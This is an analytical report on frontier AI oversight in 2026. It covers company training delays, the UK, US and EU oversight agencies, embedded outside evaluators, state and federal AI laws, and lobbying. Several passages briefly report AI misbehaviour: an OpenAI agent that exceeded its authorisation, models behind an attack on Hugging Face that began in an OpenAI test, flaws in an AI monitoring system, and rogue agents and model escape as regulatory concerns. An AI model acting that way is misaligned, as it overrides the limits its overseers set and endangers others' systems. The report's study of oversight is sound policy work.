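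Concern for reputation explains why Anthropic publicized its delay better than it explains why the company chose to delay. Anthropic had made the decision by 26 October and first disclosed it in a list of risks, where a company is unlikely to be seeking praise. It could still have expected to benefit later, and it was about to sell shares. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's November essay, according to WPXI, but investors could already have read about the delay, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward caution, though it does suggest that this delay did not frighten them.

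Self-interest explains more of the companies' caution than their statements suggest. A thief who stole a model's weights could erase a lead that cost billions of dollars, so Anthropic might have delayed training to improve its security even if it cared only about profit. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back an agent that exceeded its authorisation. Berkowitz adds a political motive for the September endorsements, which came 51 days before the US midterm elections, when members of Congress thought cracking down on AI would win votes. By promising restraint, the companies might avoid harsher rules written by others. That motive doesn't explain Anthropic's decision on Mythos well, because Washington was hostile to safety rules when Anthropic made it.

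Companies may also become more careful when their rivals do. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, which is smaller when the other company is also waiting. Anthropic's delay was due to begin after OpenAI had paused training and shelved a release. This order fits Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which people tended to respond to their rival's last move. But Amodei had called for a slower pace eight days before OpenAI's pause, so Anthropic might have delayed anyway.

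## How have the bodies that oversee AI developers changed?

No public body ordered the pauses and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn of 2026. British, American and European agencies examine frontier models, but only the European one has legal powers over developers. The British and American agencies began in the same month and have since changed their names and narrowed their purposes.

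### Three agencies, two new names

Britain's AI Safety Institute was created after the government began to put more emphasis on safety. In 2023 a minister, Viscount Camrose, told a parliamentary committee that the tone of the government's AI white paper, though not its content, had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The government had by then set up a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the institute in November 2023, when Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

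On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government said the change would support economic growth, and on the same day it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. But the institute still considered the most extreme risk. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle wrote that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

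The American change went further. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), arguing that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center still tests for cyber and biological dangers, but it is now also the industry's main contact in government and must resist burdensome foreign rules.

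The European AI Office kept its name and gained powers on a schedule. The EU AI Act imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until a year later. Amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that year ended. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), they clarified the Office's enforcement powers and postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later.

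| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | November 2023 | November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| **Founding mandate** | Test models for all risks, from bias to loss of control | Write safety guidance and test models | Apply the AI Act to general-purpose models and support trustworthy AI |
| **Mandate now** | Test models for security risks and research remedies | Test models, set voluntary standards, represent US industry's interests | The same, with enforcement |
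| **Money and staff** | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | $10 million a year | Over 125 staff in 2025, on the European Commission's budget |
| **Powers** | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand information, test models, order changes, withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The British and American budgets come from Mint's *AI oversight*, which calls the British institute the best-funded agency of its kind. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing power in the first half of 2026, so CAISI's annual budget would have covered about five hours of that spending. At $250,000 a person, it would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for equipment.

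The agencies also sit inside departments that want the industry to grow. In its annual report, Britain's science department, DSIT (2026), said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. The report also listed growth and prosperity first among the department's aims and described a unit with up to £500 million to back British AI. By September the minister for AI attended Cabinet and held a post in a department for business, innovation, science and trade, according to the address on the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

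### Access, staff and computing power

The British institute sees models before release only if developers agree to show them. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

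The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. But Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and had still let the institute test it. The restriction alone was therefore not enough reason to exclude the institute.

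Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The American official said this policy applied to every new frontier model, though the British had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier.

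ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* names the models released on 22 September as Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models. METR, a private American body, published its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 that day, but the British government's testers had apparently not seen the model.

On 12 October the UK regained access to test AI models before their release, after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

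Agencies and developers also hire from the same small pool of people. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. In 2026 Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, resigned as chair of a public research-funding agency. The MP Liam Byrne then asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.

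These moves bring in knowledge that governments would struggle to get otherwise. They also give officials a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers, though there is no public evidence that this has changed a test result. De Zoete wrote that the institute was in daily conversation with developers, while the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for the institute to answer a meeting request.

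Computing power limits what testers can find once they have access to a model. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If an AI agent breaks into a system in 2% of its attempts, a tester who pays for 10 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a success, and one who pays for 100 has an 87% chance. A criminal or a state might pay for thousands of attempts.

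Governments sometimes turn to AI developers for resources. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits and access for a new British biosecurity programme.

### One evaluation under these terms

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR API access to the final model and to a version without the usual guardrails, meaning that METR sent its requests to OpenAI's servers. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated its written answers to some of METR's questions about risk.

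The unguarded version let METR measure abilities that the public model would refuse to use, and the raw reasoning let it look for signs that the model was cheating. But the list of what OpenAI provided included neither the model's weights nor its training data. METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers about how the company trained the model and supervised it internally.

That gap mattered in July, when, according to Faegre Drinker, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind an attack on Hugging Face that began in an OpenAI test. METR had not cleared the model of such behaviour, and no outside test could have covered every way OpenAI might run it. But the danger came from OpenAI's own use of its models, which outsiders with only API access cannot see.

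METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. There is no sign that OpenAI removed a finding, but readers cannot check. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models have a serious fault that the evaluator finds, and developers block half of the reports that reveal one. Readers then learn of 15 faulty models. The other 15 are among the 85 models with no reported fault, about 18% of that group. If evaluators can announce that a developer blocked something, readers at least know which models to suspect.

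### What Washington added in 2026

On 21 May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing frontier models, the draft of which asked developers for access to their models 90 days before release. He refused to sign because he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). PPC Land (2026) attributes the delay to objections from industry, including from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

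The order Trump signed on 2 June reduced the 90 days to 30 and left participation voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that the order also required federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced models. According to EY, CAISI had made voluntary agreements on early access with several developers on 5 May, so the order partly formalised an existing practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, according to Fortune (2026).

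The public could not read the terms of these reviews. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Under the same order, the Treasury runs a clearing house for software flaws that was to use models such as Mythos to find them. The government therefore relies on some of the models it reviews.

In June the administration also showed that it could act without an AI agency by imposing temporary export restrictions that kept foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A speaker in the Lords debate said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited these emergency measures when he proposed an industry-funded body to test models under predictable rules. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly helped develop a similar plan, in which the regulator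 would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The administration had not created such a regulator by autumn. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. No law enforces the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

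On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purposes are to keep America ahead and to protect Americans' interests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its members are to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it must report within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the force is to examine how the government could respond better to incidents under existing authority, so it is not expected to propose new powers for itself.

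Unlike the Force, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can demand documents and sue companies that deceive the public. Those could include a developer that breaks its safety promises. In September an official confirmed that the FTC was investigating the large AI developers. According to press reports, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack may not have caused it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the Force's leaders, so he is investigating the companies while helping to keep them ahead of China.

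### Who watches from inside

Embedded evaluators can see some of what METR could not see through an API. Their terms still depend on contracts with each developer and differ a good deal.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026** | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary of a 61-page report; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions |
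| **METR at Anthropic, from October** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Findings without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Material for one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
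| **Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November** | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, and Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions |

The terms for outside evaluators have improved since the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the first arrangement, in which METR and Redwood sent one researcher each. By October METR had six people at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Both developers had sought much more control over publication, but Anthropic made concessions during the talks.

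Who pays the evaluators is less settled. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is due to test Anthropic's models, but it has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no significant commercial business with the developer they assess.

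Accenture also fits poorly with Anthropic's own standard. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists real independence as one of the company's four requirements, which includes having no financial or operational dependence on Anthropic. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a critical report could damage a business they share.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach to outside assessors. OpenAI pays them in money or subsidised computing power regardless of what they find, according to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures. Assessors therefore don't need to report favourable findings to be paid, though one that wants further work still has a reason to be agreeable. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's recommendations on how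 outsiders should test models. METR proposed its own terms in October, including private interviews with staff and openness about what a developer has withheld.

OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice but thinks the terms look like a retreat from Altman's September promise. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. If thezvi is right, a weaker agreement with the government has let OpenAI claim success without keeping a stronger promise.

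The developers have real secrets to protect, and METR works inside both companies. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly for security, and it requires METR's embedded team to keep its work from METR colleagues on other projects. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, although the key was only for public models. Security is a good reason to restrict what information evaluators can take out of the companies, but a much weaker reason to control their conclusions.

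### Did oversight change to suit developers or to match the danger?

If governments reshaped oversight to suit AI development, we would expect the changes to follow elections and industry complaints, and to shorten reviews, keep developers' duties voluntary, or give agencies the job of promoting the industry. If oversight grew with the danger, we would expect the changes to follow new capabilities or incidents, and to give overseers more money, access or power.

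| Change | What came before | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **UK and US institutes, November 2023** | Rapid advances in AI, including ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Danger |
| **British renaming, February 2025** | A new government with a plan for growth | Development, although the institute's funding grew that year |
| **American renaming, June 2025** | A new president | Development |
| **Voluntary US review, June 2026** | Models with strong cyber abilities, then objections to a 90-day wait | Danger for the review, development for its length |
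| **European enforcement, August 2026** | A timetable in a law of 2024 | Neither |
| **White House request on British testing, September 2026** | Models with strong cyber abilities | Neither; national control |
| **Accord and Super Intelligence Force, autumn 2026** | Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Danger for the timing, development for the voluntary form and stated aims |
| **Extra £120 million for the British institute, October 2026** | The same incidents | Danger |
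| **Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026** | The same incidents and Amodei's pledge | Danger, on terms the developers negotiated |

Britain's extra money fits the second reading best. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to the security incidents of the previous months. The same budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). But HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a commercial reason as well as a protective one, saying that security gives investors the confidence to build in Britain.

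The agencies' legal powers did not follow the same pattern as their budgets. By the end of November, none of the three had gained a new legal power over developers as a result of the attack on Hugging Face. Europe's powers came under a timetable set before the attack, and the American export restrictions of June used existing law. This is only moderate evidence that governments are protecting the industry, because legislation often takes more than a few months.

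Comparing countries makes the two readings easier to separate, since all three governments faced the same models and much the same incidents. Britain increased its institute's budget, while the United States mainly added voluntary agreements and a task force. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, has imposed the lightest duties, and the EU, which has few, has the strongest powers. That pattern fits the view that governments regulate an industry lightly when they want to keep it. But Britain has no major developer to protect and still has not given its institute legal powers. It depends on American companies for access to models and hopes to attract their investment, so it may have as much reason as the United States to keep them content.

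## Do AI laws weaken when governments compete and companies lobby?

An agency can use only the powers that lawmakers give it, and by December 2026 the US Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. The main laws came from American states and the European Union. Several ended up weaker than their first versions after companies lobbied against them and governments worried about losing an industry. More than one theory could explain this sequence, and some theories predict that competition between governments makes laws stricter.

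### What the rival theories predict

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule gives ten companies $10 million each and costs 100 million consumers $2 each. Consumers lose twice as much as the companies gain, but the companies have every reason to hire lobbyists, and most consumers will never hear of the rule. Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States where farmers used many trucks set higher limits, and states where trucks threatened the railways' business set lower ones.

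People call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it regulates. Capture does not always produce weak laws. Stigler expected industries to ask for barriers against new competitors and substitute products, and a strict rule can be one of these barriers if it costs small companies more than large ones.

Jurisdictional competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms. It becomes a race to the bottom if each government relaxes its rules for fear that firms will move. That fear is reasonable only if a firm can escape a rule by moving. A company can avoid a state's rules on data centres by building elsewhere, but New York's AI law covers models used in the state wherever their developers are based.

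In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how a large market's strict rules can raise standards elsewhere, which he called the California effect. Carmakers met California's exhaust limits because they could not afford to lose the state's drivers. Having paid for cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits in other states, and in 1990 Congress raised national standards to roughly California's level.

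Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, applied similar reasoning to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), arguing that a company will follow European rules worldwide if it needs European customers and making a separate product for them would be too expensive. For AI, this depends on the rule. Rules on training could spread because a developer trains a model once for the whole world, but the developer can easily release the finished model later in Europe or not at all.

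If regulatory capture explains the changes in AI laws, the changes should match what particular companies asked for. If governments are in a race to the bottom, the changes should follow a rival government's looser rules or a company's threat to leave. If the pull toward stricter rules is stronger, later laws should copy the strictest earlier ones, and companies that already comply should want those rules to apply to everyone.

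### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Both California bills and both versions of the RAISE Act define the largest models as those that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

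| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of such models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million training such models | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million |
| **Ban on release** | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
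| **Public safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| **Deadline to report incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Scale of harm** | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 |
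| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important difference is that SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not prohibit them from releasing a model they have themselves reported to be dangerous.

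The fines also fell. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047, but at most $1 million under SB 53, which is about what Anthropic spent on computing power every 30 minutes in the first half of 2026.

SB 53 is stronger on disclosure. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Anthropic made much the same trade five months later, when it gave up its pause pledge and promised more reports.

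Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, yet he later signed SB 53, which also relies on size. He opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests that he was thinking about keeping them there. But SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had pointed out that the bill would cover any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters.

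New York had passed a stricter bill than California's, but its amendments replaced most of the text with California's. This looks like the California effect lowering a standard instead of raising it. California's law became the common standard because the state is large and had acted first. A large market can spread whichever rule it has, and companies that want one rulebook may prefer a weak common standard to a strict one.

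Illinois's 2026 SB 315 combines duties similar to California's with annual audits by independent third parties, which California's legislators had removed from an earlier draft of SB 53. If states were racing to the bottom, we would not expect Illinois to add a duty that companies could avoid in the two states that had already legislated.

California's lawmakers have also proposed rules for the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That could weaken the law in another way, since developers would choose their certifiers and might prefer lenient ones. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. It would not require developers to hire auditors, so it would matter most alongside a law like Illinois's.

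### Europe's postponement

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Systems used in areas such as hiring and credit now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than before. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later. The Omnibus also tightened the law by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

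In July 2025, the chiefs of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying some of the Act's rules. Lobbying probably contributed, but the Commission also had a good practical reason, because the bodies writing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were badly behind schedule. The companies had also asked to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, but those started on time in August 2025.

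The Brussels effect has been weaker than Bradford's theory might suggest. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and developers sometimes release products later in Europe than elsewhere. These delays disadvantage Europeans, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes that American politicians and companies use them as an argument against the EU's AI Act.

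### The attempts to override state laws

Under preemption, a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. The rule can set a ceiling that no state may exceed, or a floor that still allows stricter state laws. Technology companies generally want a ceiling. The economist at their trade group CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on that forecast. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

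In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the vote was not a case of one party blocking the other.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws that conflict with it. None of these steps was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State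 AI* (2026) points out. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel state laws on their own.

The serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws was a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have blocked those laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the preemption.

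Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and section 9(b) would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. California's and New York's laws deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's law covers all three. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

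The midterm elections of 3 November changed the Democrats' position. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make section 9(b) a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, her new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI that helps to build new models. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and the full text was not public.

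The state laws remain in force for now. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, but most bills need 60 Senate votes, so they will need four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing "the consequences of their inaction".

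### What the companies spent

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a spike in federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The watchdog put the quarter's total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). But the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million:

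- Nvidia reported $2.15 million.
- Anthropic reported $2.11 million.
- OpenAI reported $1.53 million.

Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, so the trend is more reliable than the total. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. Not all of this spending was about safety laws. Anthropic also lobbied on export controls and electricity costs, and OpenAI on antitrust protection for companies that share information.

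Much more money went into the elections. Super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million and received large sums from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million and received money from Anthropic and Amodei. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

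Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with ten of the 17 Public First backed. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's success because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

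The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in a congressional primary and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. The spending can't explain why New York weakened his law, because lawmakers had agreed on the changes six months earlier. It could still have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring similar bills. Leading the Future also lost support over the spending. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the fund's only named Democratic donor left.

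Helping a candidate win did not guarantee their support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, which gives politicians a reason to go against their donors.

### The bills that companies write or support

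Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from lawsuits over mass deaths or huge financial losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI's support is close to what Stigler's theory predicts, since the bill would have given developers legal protection in exchange for documents they were mostly producing anyway.

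In October Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly circulating its own federal bill. The company confirmed this and said the bill would implement proposals it had published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and give outside evaluators access. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster would also have to result from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

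Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

Anthropic had a recent commercial reason to want this procedure. In June, export restrictions forced it to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and requiring a judge's approval might have prevented that. The public also has a reason to want the procedure, because a government that can close a product in 90 minutes can use that power against a company it dislikes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

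Safety advocates were angrier. They complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company is unusual in depending on their good opinion, and *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes it as suddenly on the defensive.

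### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei set out an outline for federal legislation with five parts:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
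- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors.
- **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy more capable systems until they met matching safety standards.

This outline is considerably stricter than the October bill. The government would no longer need to show an imminent disaster, and states could go further than federal law in most areas. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, so a developer that complied with the law could still lose a lawsuit, the opposite of the protection OpenAI supported in Illinois. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that the tests and audits would constrain developers much, because the major developers already test their models and the outline doesn't specify what would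 make a test hard to pass.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei called the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. At 60 to 90 days, it is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. If a new model made research 20% faster, a developer would lose 12 to 18 days of work at the old pace. If it doubled the pace, the loss would be the full waiting period. The rule therefore slows developers little now, but would slow them much more as AI begins to speed up its own development.

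The rule's success would depend on how it defines a much more capable model. A developer could avoid ever having to wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, none of which counted as a large advance. To prevent this, the law would need to add up the improvements since the last waiting period.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

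### Do the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that the companies should not be allowed to form a "safety cartel". He thinks many of their safety concerns are genuine. But OpenAI and Anthropic have spent enormous sums, sell to customers who can leave easily, and face cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Mozilla estimated in a September report that such models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Kristy Loke of King's College London finds the timing of the companies' calls for a slower pace suspicious.

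The main reply is that these rules mostly exempt small companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Start-ups below those limits would be exempt, and the waiting period would most hurt whichever developer had the best new model.

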